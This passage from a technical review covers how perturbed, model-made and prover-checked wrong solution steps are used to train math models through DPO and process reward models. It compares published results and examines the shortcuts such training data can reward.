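Step-Controlled DPO scored higher in all eight comparisons, but by 0.6 points or less in four of them. The large gap for MathCoder-Mistral-7B is partly due to a weak baseline. Plain DPO had reached 79.2% and 42.9% with fewer ordinary pairs, so the extra pairs made that model worse.

These gains likely arise because both responses share a correct opening, which confines their differences to the later steps. Greater plausibility can't explain the gains, because the raised temperature makes the errors slightly less typical of the model than those in the ordinary pairs. A program's edits also confine the differences in this way, usually to a greater degree.

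#### Correcting the model's own arithmetic

In *MDPO* (Lin, 2025), GPT-4 finds the first calculation error in the model's solution and corrects that step. *MDPO* keeps the pair only if the corrected solution goes on to reach the right answer. The result looks like a perturbed pair, with one wrong calculation beside its correct version, but the model made the error itself.

Lin trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct on these pairs alone and tested it on MATH and GSM-HARD, a version of GSM8K with larger, more awkward numbers. Unlike standard DPO, the MDPO loss also averages over tokens and has no reference model.

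| Training | GSM-HARD | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.1 | 54.2 |
| DPO on whole solutions | 42.6 | 54.6 |
| Step-DPO | 42.9 | 55.1 |
| Corrected calculation errors | 45.5 | 55.9 |

The gain is largest on the test with the hardest arithmetic, as one would expect if the model had learned to calculate better. However, Lin also added training problems with more complex numbers, and practice on the correct steps may have been enough to produce the gain. Lin did not train a version that paired the same correct steps with errors made by a program. That comparison would use the same problems and chosen responses, so any difference would come from the errors.

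### Selecting the hard cases

Another option is to collect many wrong solutions and keep only those that are nearly right, often called hard negatives. In *Hard Negative Sample-Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*, Lu, Zhu and Yu (2025) started with about 600,000 solutions and kept roughly 10,000 pairs. An automatic verifier scored each solution on six kinds of flaw: content, missing or redundant steps, order, logic, symbols and the final answer. A weighted sum of these scores measured how wrong the solution was overall. Solutions qualified as hard negatives if this sum was between 0.3 and 0.7 and at least one structural or logical score was high.

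In one example, John buys 4 notebooks at $3 each with a 10% discount and pays with a $20 bill. The rejected solution correctly calculates the discounted price as $10.80, but then subtracts the original $12 from $20 and gives $8 as the change. The wrong answer adds 0.25 to the overall measure, and the logical contradiction adds 0.08. Smaller flaws bring the total to 0.37, so the solution qualifies.

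A program could easily have made this mistake by replacing 10.80 with 12, a number from earlier in the solution, and recomputing the result. A program can therefore generate some plausible mistakes without a model if it follows a better rule than drawing random digits.

Lu, Zhu and Yu compared their selected pairs with random pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, using the same number of training steps for both. The models had 1.5 billion parameters, and the scores are averages over several runs.

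| Starting model | No DPO, GSM8K | Random pairs, GSM8K | Selected pairs, GSM8K | No DPO, MATH | Random pairs, MATH | Selected pairs, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 71.9 | 72.6 | 74.2 | 55.3 | 54.5 | 57.2 |
| The same model after fine-tuning | 76.3 | 77.1 | 80.1 | 65.2 | 64.1 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 83.4 | 84.0 | 86.2 | 76.2 | 75.3 | 77.7 |

Selected pairs were better in all six cases, by 1.6 to 3.0 points, and repeated runs of the same method differed by much less. Random pairs made all three models worse on MATH. Lu, Zhu and Yu suggest that final answers are a noisy guide to the quality of reasoning on hard problems, since a solution can reach the right answer through bad reasoning or a wrong one despite mostly good reasoning.

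The result doesn't isolate the effect of plausible errors, because the verifier also influenced the choice of correct solutions and the weight of each pair. The weighting even works against plausibility, since it favours solutions to which the model being trained assigns low probability, while the selection rule favours errors that the model makes with confidence. The wrong solutions also came from a model with 7 billion parameters, not from the small models being trained. Errors from another model can apparently be useful, as long as they are close to a correct solution.

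### Why the results can't settle the ranking

No one seems to have compared random edits, designed edits and the model's own errors using the same model, problems and number of pairs. Among studies of random edits, *PORT* comes closest with its experiment on steps from weaker models, but it scrambled the digits in those steps too.

Comparing scores across papers doesn't answer the question. Xu and colleagues and Lin both trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct with ordinary DPO on its own solutions, but the MATH score rose by 6.0 points in Xu and colleagues' paper and by 0.4 in Lin's. That 5.6-point gap is larger than any gap between sources of error within either paper, so a method's score may depend more on the rest of the training setup than on its rejected responses.

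A fair test would keep the correct solutions fixed and change only the rejected steps. One version would scramble the digits, another would swap in a number from elsewhere in the problem and recompute, and a third would use the model's own incorrect solutions, each cut off at the first wrong step. A baseline would train on the correct solutions alone. The results of Xu and colleagues suggest that this baseline could be hard to outperform.

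### Which mistakes do models make?

Imitating common mistakes requires knowing which mistakes are common, and published counts disagree. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o find the first error in wrong MATH solutions and assign it to a type. For the Qwen2-7B models, about 60% of these first errors were calculation errors, and all five kinds of slip together made up about 75%. GPT-4o's answers matched a manual check in 46 of 50 cases.

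Gao and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM Critics Help Catch Bugs in Mathematics* that logical errors are the most common type on MATH. On GSM8K, Golovneva and colleagues' annotators marked far more missing steps than arithmetic errors.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of model. Xu and colleagues also counted errors for two other models on MATH, and for three models on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems:

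| Model and test | Calculation | Substitution | Omitted term | Order or operator | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 33.5% | 28.0% | 6.5% | 2.9% | 29.0% |
| Ministral-8B, MATH | 27.0% | 27.5% | 9.4% | 2.6% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2-7B, SVAMP | 22.6% | 25.5% | 5.7% | 5.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SVAMP | 15.5% | 45.1% | 4.9% | 5.6% | 28.9% |
| Ministral-8B, SVAMP | 23.4% | 27.4% | 7.3% | 12.9% | 29.0% |

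The share of errors that count as slips also depends on the categories. Xu and colleagues would class writing 48 + 15 instead of 48 + 45 as a wrong substitution, which they treat as a slip. Someone else could reasonably call it a logical error, because the model has failed to match the numbers to what they represent. Under Xu and colleagues' categories, 71% of Llama-3.1-8B's errors on MATH are slips, but about 65% of the same errors are logical if substitutions, omissions, order errors and everything under "other" count as logical.

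For arithmetic edits, the narrower categories are more informative. Changing only the result of an equation, as in 4 × 12 = 58, imitates a calculation error. On MATH, calculation errors make up between a quarter and 60% of all errors, depending on the model. Replacing an operand and recomputing imitates a wrong substitution. Scrambling every digit nearly always changes both sides of the equation, so it imitates neither kind of error well.

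The remaining "other" errors are mostly misunderstandings of the problem or a concept, which a simple edit can't easily imitate. Compared with the original Qwen2-7B, these errors increased under both RISE and ordinary DPO, though slightly less under RISE. Both methods reduced the number of predefined slips, and RISE reduced it more. Wrong substitutions and omitted terms became less common only under RISE.

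Over the same training, the number of wrong MATH answers fell from about 2,390 to 2,005. Other errors increased, so if GPT-4o's classification is accurate, slips must have fallen by more than 385, which is over a fifth of their original number. Qwen2-7B thus improved only on the kinds of error that the edits imitate. That fits the idea that models learn from errors like their own. However, fine-tuning on correct solutions gave most of the same gain in accuracy, and Xu and colleagues don't break down the errors for that version.

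### What training mostly uses now

Current methods for mathematical reasoning rely mainly on supervised fine-tuning with synthetic solutions, followed by reinforcement learning. *AgentMath* (2025), for example, fine-tunes a model on synthetic solutions that mix written reasoning with code, then applies reinforcement learning. In one comparison after reinforcement learning, a version that used code solved 76.2% of the 2024 AIME problems and 67.5% of the 2025 problems, while a text-only version solved 68.7% and 57.5%. When code does the calculations, the model has fewer arithmetic mistakes to unlearn, so rejected responses made by editing the arithmetic are less useful.

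Reinforcement learning also changes where the wrong answers come from. The model being trained attempts each problem many times, and the reward separates its correct attempts from its incorrect ones. These mistakes stay current as the model improves, whereas a fixed set of rejected responses may contain mistakes the model no longer makes. However, a reward based only on the final answer doesn't show where the error is. In a perturbed solution, that location is known without extra labeling because the error was inserted deliberately.

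Learners' own errors can also help in supervised training. In *Enhancing Long-Chain Reasoning Distillation through Error-Aware Self-Reflection* (2026), a smaller model learns from a stronger model's solutions after rewriting them to take account of its own mistakes. This improved results on several math tests by more than 2% over all the alternatives tried. Inserted errors were less effective in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (ICLR 2026), which used them to try to teach models the self-correction that others had observed after reinforcement learning. It found no significant improvement even on simple tasks.

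## How do perturbed steps become training data for process reward models?

Training a process reward model (PRM) requires a label for every step. When a program edits one step of a correct solution, most of those labels are already known. If it changes S3 of the pencil solution to 48 + 45 = 83, S3 is incorrect. S1 and S2 are unchanged, so they are correct, and only S4 still needs a labeling decision.

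### What to do with the steps after the edit

One option is to drop S4. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, removed all steps after the first error because their validity no longer mattered and they might confuse the model. Chi and Wang keep the later steps and label them all incorrect. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, judge each step only by whether it follows from the problem and the earlier results, even if those results are wrong, so 83 − 20 = 63 counts as a correct step.

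Labelling the later steps incorrect makes most sense if the program has recomputed them. Otherwise S4 is still 93 − 20 = 73, and the model learns to reject a step that is correct for the problem.

The choice also affects how much a model can learn from a step's position alone. Suppose the training data has equal numbers of original and altered pencil solutions, and the edit is equally likely to fall on any of the four steps. The table gives the share of "incorrect" labels at each position.

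| Step | Later steps dropped | Later steps labelled incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| S2 | 14.3% | 25.0% |
| S3 | 16.7% | 37.5% |
| S4 | 20.0% | 50.0% |

In the right-hand column, a model can lower its loss considerably just by giving late steps lower scores. Dropping the later steps makes a step's position less predictive of its label, but still somewhat predictive.

A test can also use a different rule from the training data for which steps count as incorrect. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) trains models to reject everything after the first error. The default score of PRMBench, a test for process reward models, counts only the flawed steps as incorrect, so the researchers did not use it.

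### How the labels compare with human and sampled ones

Human labellers are expensive, but they can be given the solutions that are most useful to label. For PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues mostly chose solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from their best reward model at the time. In a smaller experiment that used a large reward model in place of the labellers, they estimated that this kind of selection made the data about 2.6 times as efficient. A program that edits random steps doesn't target useful examples in this way. Human labels also contain errors. In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put the accuracy of PRM800K at around 80%.

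Labels from sampled completions need no people, but they need eight completions per step, or 32 for the pencil solution. They also go wrong in a predictable way. Suppose a step is correct and the model finishes the problem successfully with probability $p$. If the completions are independent, the chance that all eight fail, so that the correct step gets a bad label, is

$$(1-p)^8 .$$

If each completion from a correct step succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that all eight fail and the step gets a bad label is only 0.4% when $p$ is one half, but 43% when $p$ is 0.1. A false step can also get a good label, because the model sometimes recovers from it. If it recovers one time in ten, at least one of the eight completions succeeds 57% of the time. Correct steps are therefore mislabeled most often on hard problems, and false steps on easy ones.

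Zhang and colleagues compared label sources by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on each. They tested the trained models on ProcessBench, which measures how often a model finds the first error in a flawed solution and how often it accepts a correct one. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of these two accuracies. They also had each model choose the best of eight candidate solutions on seven other tests, and measured how often the chosen answer was right.

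| Source of labels | Solutions | ProcessBench F1 | GSM8K part | Omni-MATH part | Best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled completions (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 64.3 |
| Sampled completions (their own data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 65.9 |
| Verdicts of a larger language model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 65.3 |
| Humans (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 64.9 |

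Human labels gave the best F1 with the least data. Sampled labels did best on grade-school problems but fell far behind on Omni-MATH, the set of Olympiad-level problems. The model trained on the study's own sampled labels accepted only 54.4% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions, as one would expect if many correct steps had been mislabeled. The model trained on Math-Shepherd data accepted 95.0% of the correct solutions but found only 4.0% of the errors.

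The order nearly reverses in the last column, and none of the four models beat the 66.2 scored by a majority vote among the eight answers. Zhang and colleagues explain that choosing the best of several solutions rewards a correct final answer, even if the working is flawed. Sampled labels estimate the chance of reaching that answer, so they suit this test better than checking steps. A gain in choosing among solutions is therefore weak evidence that a model checks the working.

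Keeping only the sampled labels that match a second source improves their quality. Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if the language model's verdicts and the completions indicated the same error location. About 40% of the data remained, and it worked about as well as the full set labeled with the language model's verdicts. *ScalePRM* (2025) uses no reference answers and derives its labels by pooling a model's many attempts to verify the same solution.

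An edited solution requires no labelling calls, and its labels are correct whenever the edit produces an error. Kamoi and colleagues object that these errors are artificial and unnatural. Zhang and colleagues didn't include edited solutions in their comparison, so the evidence for them comes from studies that each used different models and tests.

### Ranking a correct step above three wrong ones

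Zhu and colleagues started with edits that need no language model. Their verifier is a small text classifier, DeBERTa-v3-large, which scores a step given the problem and the steps before it. For each correct step, they made three wrong ones by replacing an operand, taking a later step from the same solution, and taking a step from an unrelated problem. For S3 of the pencil solution, these might be 48 + 12 = 60, 93 − 20 = 73, and "The train travels 3 × 60 = 180 miles".

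Instead of labelling the steps correct or incorrect, they trained the verifier to rank them, with a loss whose standard form is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{3} \alpha_i \max\big(0,\; m_i - (s - s_i)\big) .$$

$s$ is the score of the correct step, $s_i$ is the score of a wrong one, and $\alpha_i$ is a weight. The margin $m_i$ is how far the correct step should outscore the wrong one, which is 0.3 for the step with the replaced operand, 0.6 for the later step and 0.9 for the unrelated step. The paper's printed formula omits the maximum, but without it the margins would have no effect on training. If the correct step scores 0.95 and the wrong steps score 0.75, 0.30 and 0.10, the differences are 0.20, 0.65 and 0.85. With equal weights of 1, the first pair adds 0.10 to the loss, the second adds nothing, and the third adds 0.05.

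The margins reflect how obvious an error is, not how much harm it does. The verifier learns to score a wrong operand higher than a step that comes too early, even though a wrong operand usually ruins the answer and an early step can be harmless.

This first stage used 22,362 examples from GSM8K. In a second stage, Llama2-7b wrote ten candidates for the next step, and the verifier ranked them by score. Zhu and colleagues used the candidate at the steepest drop in score as the new wrong step, replacing the one with the changed operand. They trained the arithmetic verifier on 150,000 such examples, but the only evidence that the new steps were wrong was the verifier's own low score.

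To test the verifier, they mixed each of 500 correct steps from the GSM8K test set with nine steps written by Llama2-7b, and recorded where the verifier ranked the correct one. The mean reciprocal rank is the average score when first place counts as 1, second as one half, third as one third, and so on.

| Ranking by | Mean reciprocal rank | First place | Top three | Top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
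| Chance | 0.29 | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| ChatGPT | 0.48 | 32% | 49% | 67% |
| Verifier | 0.59 | 41% | 69% | 86% |

The verifier clearly beat ChatGPT, but the test has two weaknesses. Some of the nine other steps may have been correct. The reference step also differed from them in style. The second stage of training had paired reference steps with Llama2-7b's steps in the same way, so the verifier could have learned to tell them apart by style.

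Style can't explain the verifier's success at guiding a model as it writes, because every candidate step comes from the same model. When the verifier chose among candidate steps, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 22.0% to 31.2% for Llama2-7b, from 41.7% to 58.3% for Llama2-70b, and from 68.8% to 75.9% for ChatGPT. A majority vote over ten ordinary solutions reached 28.1%, 64.8% and 81.3% for the same models, so voting alone worked better than the verifier alone for the two stronger ones. Using both gave 32.1%, 67.6% and 83.5%. Zhu and colleagues give no separate results for the first stage, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the programmed edits.

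### Inserting six kinds of error with a language model

A language model can insert kinds of error that simple rules can't. Li, Luo and Du (2024), in *FG-PRM*, defined six kinds and had Llama-3-70B insert them in two passes. In the first pass, the model decides whether a step could contain a given kind of error. A step without a calculation, for example, can't contain a calculation error. In the second pass, it reads the problem, the correct steps so far, instructions and two examples, then writes a wrong next step. From 700 solutions each for GSM8K and MATH, they produced 12,000 examples per benchmark, balanced across the six kinds. They chose Llama-3-70B partly for its cost, estimating that GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have cost over $400 for 12,000 examples with only slightly better results.

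The table shows how well separate PRMs, each trained for a different kind of error, found inserted errors in MATH solutions. F1 here combines the share of flagged steps that contain the error with the share of errors flagged.

| Kind of error | Equivalent in the pencil problem | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the problem | 4 × 15 = 60 pencils | 0.488 |
| Contradicts an earlier step | 58 + 45 = 103, after S1 gave 48 | 0.549 |
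| Ignores the instructions | gives the number of pens as the answer | 0.529 |
| Calculation error | 4 × 12 = 58 | 0.398 |
| Contradicts a known fact | "20 items are two dozen" | 0.422 |
| Invents a fact | "by the law of stationery, pens count double" | 0.608 |

The average is 0.499, about the same as GPT-3.5 (0.513) and Claude 3 Haiku (0.490) with careful prompts and no training. The lowest score is for calculation errors, the only kind that a calculator could check, but the precision and recall that Li and colleagues report for these errors imply an F1 of about 0.47 instead.

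They also tested the models on solutions that GPT-3.5 wrote itself and five researchers annotated. For steps that contradicted the problem, the specialised model's F1 was 0.526, compared with 0.394 for an ordinary PRM. So the specialised model could also detect errors that hadn't been inserted, at least of this kind. The 0.526 isn't comparable with the 0.488 above, because the researchers selected 50 solutions for each kind of error that all contained it.

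The clearest evidence on the value of the inserted errors comes from choosing among 64 candidate solutions generated by Llama-3-70B. For each solution, Li and colleagues sum the log probabilities that each step is free of the error each of the six models checks for, then pick the solution with the highest total. The reward models below are all based on LongFormer, a small text model.

| Method | Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
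|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | none | 88% | 48% |
| One PRM | 700 human-labelled solutions per benchmark | 89% | 53% |
| One PRM | 12,000 solutions with sampled labels | 91% | 54% |
| One PRM | 12,000 solutions per benchmark with inserted errors | 89% | 54% |
| Six PRMs | the same solutions with inserted errors | 94% | 57% |

A single PRM trained on inserted errors did no better than one trained on sampled labels, and hardly better than one trained on a few hundred human-labelled solutions. Results improved only with six models. Li and colleagues credit the detailed error types, but averaging the outputs of six models often helps whatever their training data. A comparison with six PRMs trained on the same correct-or-incorrect labels would have shown how much the error types matter. Each test had only 100 problems, so a gap of three points is three problems, and the standard error of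 a single MATH score is about five points.

Dropping any one of the six models lowered the scores. In a version based on Llama-3-8B, dropping the model for calculation errors lowered them the most, by four points on GSM8K and five on MATH. A single model that classified errors by type reached only 90% on GSM8K and 54% on MATH when based on LongFormer. Li and colleagues found that it was biased towards predicting "no error", since few steps in its training data contained any particular type of error.

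Outside mathematics, Zeng and colleagues also had a language model insert specific errors into correct solutions, but adding the resulting steps to the training data didn't significantly improve their reward model.

### Checking each error with a prover

Chi and Wang prove that the new step is wrong, which neither of the previous methods does. They insert errors into chains of symbolic logic, so a program called a prover can test whether a step follows from the earlier ones. A language model then translates the correct and altered chains into prose, using the same names and background for both so that style doesn't distinguish them.

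In one example, exactly one of two statements is true: a character called London grew up near the coast, or London learned to navigate by sound. An earlier step has ruled out the first, so the second must be true. The altered step concludes that the second is false, as if the two statements had to be both true or both false.

Confusions between logical connectives like this one make up 54% of the 20,000 training examples. Together with other errors that break a rule or contradict the established facts, they account for 78.5%. The remaining 21.5% are structural errors, in which a step may be true but comes in the wrong place or lacks support. For these, the prover checks the order and direction of the reasoning instead of whether the step can be derived.

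Labelling every step after an error incorrect can give identical steps opposite labels when the error is structural. In another example, the altered chain skips a necessary deduction but reaches the same true conclusion as the original. The last two steps are the same in both chains, but they are labelled "incorrect" in the altered chain and "correct" in the original. To tell them apart, a model has to detect the earlier gap. Chi and Wang also count a repeated step as an error, in 5.9% of examples, although a repeated true statement remains true.

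#### Results on logic

Chi and Wang used their reward models to choose among eight solutions on seven tests of logic and language. The average score rose from 0.528 to 0.591 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.567 to 0.615 for Qwen-2.5-7B. The best competing reward models scored 0.575 with Llama and 0.610 with Qwen. With 5,000 training examples instead of 20,000, the Llama average was 0.545.

The comparison with majority voting is less reliable. Chi and Wang report an average of 0.574 for voting with Llama, but the seven scores they list average 0.609, which would put voting ahead of their reward model. On one of the seven tests, the score for voting is higher than the share of problems where at least one of the eight answers was right. This is impossible, so that part of the table contains a mistake. The Qwen figures are consistent, and the reward model beats voting by 0.615 to 0.540.

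#### Results on mathematics

Chi and Wang tested the Llama model on ProcessBench to see whether the training transfers to mathematics. The table lists their scores alongside others on the same benchmark. Zhang and colleagues tested the two models with sampled labels, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested the last four models in October 2026.

| Model | F1 |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no added training | 4.1 |
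| Llama-3.1-8B, 5,000 logic examples | 10.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 20,000 logic examples | 19.2 |
| Two Llama-3.1-8B models trained on sampled labels in mathematics | 26.6 and 28.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, no added training | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.9 |

The steady rise shows some transfer to math, since the training data contained no mathematical solutions. The Llama models trained on sampled labels are the fairest comparison, and their lead over the logic-trained model comes entirely from the GSM8K and MATH problems. On OlympiadBench, the logic-trained model scored 18.6, and the other two scored 13.8 and 16.9. On Omni-MATH, all three scored about 16.

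The starting score of 4.1 probably understates how well Llama could detect errors. Because F1 is a harmonic mean, a model that accepts almost everything scores close to zero even if it gives flawed steps slightly lower scores. Kamoi and colleagues measured the chance that a correct step scores higher than an incorrect one, which doesn't depend on the cut-off. Untrained Llama-3.1-8B reached 67.4% on ProcessBench, where guessing gives 50%. Part of the rise from 4.1 to 19.2 may therefore come from a better cut-off rather than better detection.

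Even so, 19.2 is far below the scores of current models such as Qwen3-4B, which is half the size of Llama-3.1-8B and was not trained as a verifier. Qwen3-4B writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict, while Chi and Wang's model outputs only "true" or "false" for each step and so cannot redo a calculation first.

#### Finding the first error

Chi and Wang tested five general language models, and all five were worse at finding the first error in a logical chain than at judging its steps. The right-hand column shows the drop expected if a model judged each step independently with the accuracy in the first column, assuming eight-step chains and an error equally likely at any step.

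| Model | Steps judged correctly | First error found | Expected from independent verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1 | 94.1% | 82.5% | 77% |
| GPT-5 | 86.6% | 57.5% | 55% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 63.2% | 10.3% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.8% | 33.3% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 47.9% | 16.0% | 11% |

Finding the first error in a solution is harder than judging a single step, mostly because small error rates add up over a chain of steps. For Gemini-3.1, GPT-5 and GPT-4o, the drop in accuracy is roughly what one would expect from having to get several verdicts right in a row. Only Kimi-K2.5 did clearly worse than that, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did better. A PRM therefore needs very high accuracy on single steps to be useful for finding the first error.

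### Letting a prover label a model's own errors

Verification programs can also label mistakes that nobody inserted. Kamoi and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B write solutions in formal notation, and checked each step with two such programs, Z3 and Isabelle. This produced 40,000 labelled steps, half of them incorrect. Training on these steps raised the chance of ranking a correct ProcessBench step above an incorrect one from 67.4% to 77.3% for Llama and from 75.9% to 85.8% for Qwen, even though ProcessBench solutions are in ordinary prose rather than formal notation. A side effect was excessive strictness, as when the trained Llama model gave a low score to a solution that harmlessly rounded 5.444… to 5.44.

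Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues label the sentences of proofs written in prose. Claude models write each sentence with a matching line in Lean, without seeing whether the lines pass Lean's check. The first line that fails marks the first error. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues then use a second model call to identify proofs that failed only because of the code, not the mathematics, and discard them. This produced 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labelled steps.

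The errors occurred in real solution attempts, but their labels are less certain than those of a verified edit. Claude Opus 5 reviewed samples of 30 flagged steps from each of the two largest classes of mathematical error and judged 13 in each sample to be sound. According to Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, most of these steps were correct, but their Lean lines failed for technical reasons.

Training on these labels still helped. The table compares versions of Qwen3-4B after the same number of training updates. The first test comes from the same source as the Lean training data, and Hard2Verify is an independent test on difficult proofs.

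| Training data | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 37.1 | 74.3 |
| PRM800K | 60.3 | 63.1 | 83.0 |
| Lean labels | 74.7 | 72.8 | 74.9 |

Lean labels worked better on proofs, and human labels worked better on the short solutions in ProcessBench. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues point out that those solutions resemble the ones in PRM800K, and that ProcessBench is more lenient about missing justifications. They didn't train a model on the same proofs labeled by a language model, so part of the advantage on proofs may come from training on proofs rather than from the Lean labels.

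## Can a model spot an edit without checking the mathematics?

Even when the labels are correct, a model may learn a shortcut, such as rejecting odd-looking numbers, instead of checking the mathematics. To find out what a model has learned, researchers have to identify the clues each edit leaves and remove them one at a time.

### Clues in the pencil solution

| Clue | Example | Shortcut it rewards | How to remove it |
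|---|---|---|---|
| A number that appears nowhere else | 4 × 12 = 58, with no other 58 | Reject numbers that occur only once | Carry 58 into S3 |
| A result that the next step ignores | S1 gives 58, S3 uses 48 | Compare each result with later lines | Carry 58 into S3 |
| An improbable digit | 71 + 06 = 52 | Reject leading zeros, stray decimals and numbers of the wrong size | Use near misses, or results from other solutions |
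| A missing step | S3 uses 45, but no line produces it | Reject unexplained numbers, or short solutions | Leave out the pens entirely and finish with 48 − 20 = 28 |
| A misplaced step | S3 comes before S1 | Reject any unfamiliar order | Add harmless swaps, such as S2 before S1, labelled correct |

A model can detect a misplaced step from the error itself. If it detects that S3 uses 48 before any line has produced it, it has checked the order properly, provided the new order is invalid.

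Scrambling every digit leaves the most clues. S3 contains three two-digit numbers, so 27% of its scrambled versions have at least one leading zero, which correct solutions almost never contain. In S1, both numbers on the left side match numbers in the problem in only 0.6% of the possible outcomes, so a model could reject more than 99% of the scrambled versions by looking for the numbers in the problem, without multiplying.

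Some models can't use the ignored result to spot the edit. A PRM built on an ordinary language model reads from left to right, so it can't compare 58 with the later 48 when it scores S1. It could only give S3 a low score, and training data that stop at the first error leave that step out. A verifier that scores the solution at the end can use the mismatch.

A careful teacher would also check 58 in S1 against 48 in S3, but this comparison involves no calculation and doesn't show which line is wrong. If S1 were correct and S3 read 58 + 45 = 103, the same two numbers would disagree, but the first error would be in S3.

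A model can also check a solution only in part. Since 4 × 2 = 8, the last digit of 4 × 12 must be 8, which rules out 47 but not 58. If a program changes one digit of a two-digit result at random, this rule catches half of the edits. Full multiplication catches them all, but it doesn't catch a change to 4 × 15 = 60, because the product is correct and only a comparison with the problem shows that the 15 is wrong.

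### Five tests that separate the explanations

The table shows how four idealized models would respond. One redoes each calculation, one compares numbers between lines, one looks for unusual numbers, and one compares each step with the problem.

| Test | Calculates | Compares lines | Looks for unusual numbers | Compares with problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold out an edit type: 48 − 45 = 93, after training only on wrong results | rejects | accepts | accepts | rejects |
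| Propagate the error: 4 × 12 = 58, then 58 + 45 = 103 | rejects | accepts | depends on the number | accepts |
| Edit harmlessly: 4 × 12 = 48.00 | accepts | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| Hide the problem: 4 × 15 = 60, carried forward | accepts, as before | accepts, as before | no change | stops rejecting |
| Score the edited number alone: 48 or 58 | chance | chance | above chance | chance |

The last test shows the number without its context because a low probability in context proves little. A language model may give 58 a low probability after "4 × 12 =" because it can multiply. If a model, or even a simple classifier, can pick out the edited numbers from the numbers alone, the edits have left a pattern unrelated to the arithmetic.

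A real model may combine several strategies, so one test can't settle the matter. The most demanding held-out test uses the model's own mistakes instead of edited solutions.

### Models that can add but accept false sums

The best evidence on propagated errors comes from *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025), which tested four small language models and then examined their internal workings. Each problem adds two single-digit numbers. A typical solution gives 5 + 8 = 13 and then states that Jane has 13 apples, and the model must judge whether the solution is valid. The researchers put a wrong number in the equation, a wrong number in the final statement, or the same wrong number in both.

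The table gives the percentage of pairs in which a model judged both the correct and the false solution rightly. Guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Error in the equation | Error in the final statement | Same error in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.5 | 59.0 | 12.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0 | 98.5 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7 | 86.4 | 12.3 |
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | 89.5 | 89.4 | 41.0 |

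All four models got every sum right when they had to complete the equation themselves. But they usually failed to reject a solution that contained 5 + 8 = 16 and then repeated the wrong total as 16 apples. Qwen2.5-Math was the best at catching errors when the equation and the text gave different totals, and the worst when the totals matched. Scores can fall below 25% because a model that calls every solution valid gets every pair wrong.

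Bertolazzi and colleagues traced which internal connections affected the verdict. Many led to attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. Some heads in the lower and middle layers, which the researchers call consistency heads, respond strongly when the digits in the equation match those in the final statement.

To test the influence of consistency heads, the researchers gave each model solutions with 16 in both places, but replaced the activity of two to six of these heads with activity recorded from a mismatched solution. All four models then caught many more of the errors. This shows that the heads can change a verdict, but not how much they normally contribute, because the researchers had amplified the replacement activity more than threefold.

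The correct sum seems to form too late to affect the comparison. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity could reliably recover the sum only from the higher layers. Copying activity from layer 22 of Qwen2.5-1.5B back into layer 1 raised accuracy on the repeated errors by about 81 percentage points. Phi-3-Mini was the only model whose middle layers held much information about the sum, and it was also the best at catching repeated errors, which fits this explanation.

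The search for connections used only errors that a comparison can catch, so it was likely to find heads that compare. The poor scores on repeated errors are stronger evidence because they don't depend on that search. But they come from small models that had to answer immediately. A model that first writes out 5 + 8 = 13 can then catch the false 16 just by comparing the two results.

Larger models recover from false results more often. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) had 13 models finish GSM8K solutions from opening steps in which a program had made one result false, such as 9 × 4 = 15. In that example the text stops at the false line, so no later step contradicts it and a solver has to recalculate to notice the error. Accuracy fell by 50–60% in small models and much less in large ones. Skipped steps reduced small models' accuracy by only about 10%.

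A model that solves problems well may not judge solutions well. In *MathDebugger*, Liang, Qiang and colleagues (2025) had models judge 2,000 human-labelled answers. On the 800 easier ones, accepting every answer would have been right 79.6% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B was right 82.4% of the time, and its math-specialized version 79.1%.

### What reward models react to

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, had four reward models choose the best of several solutions without seeing the problem. In other trials, the researchers removed half of the steps or paired each solution with the wrong problem. The table shows the average accuracy of the chosen solutions on four math tests. The Skywork models chose among 16 solutions and the Llama models among 8.

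| What the reward model saw | Skywork 1.5B | Skywork 7B | Llama outcome model | Llama process model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem and full solution | 66.5 | 67.4 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
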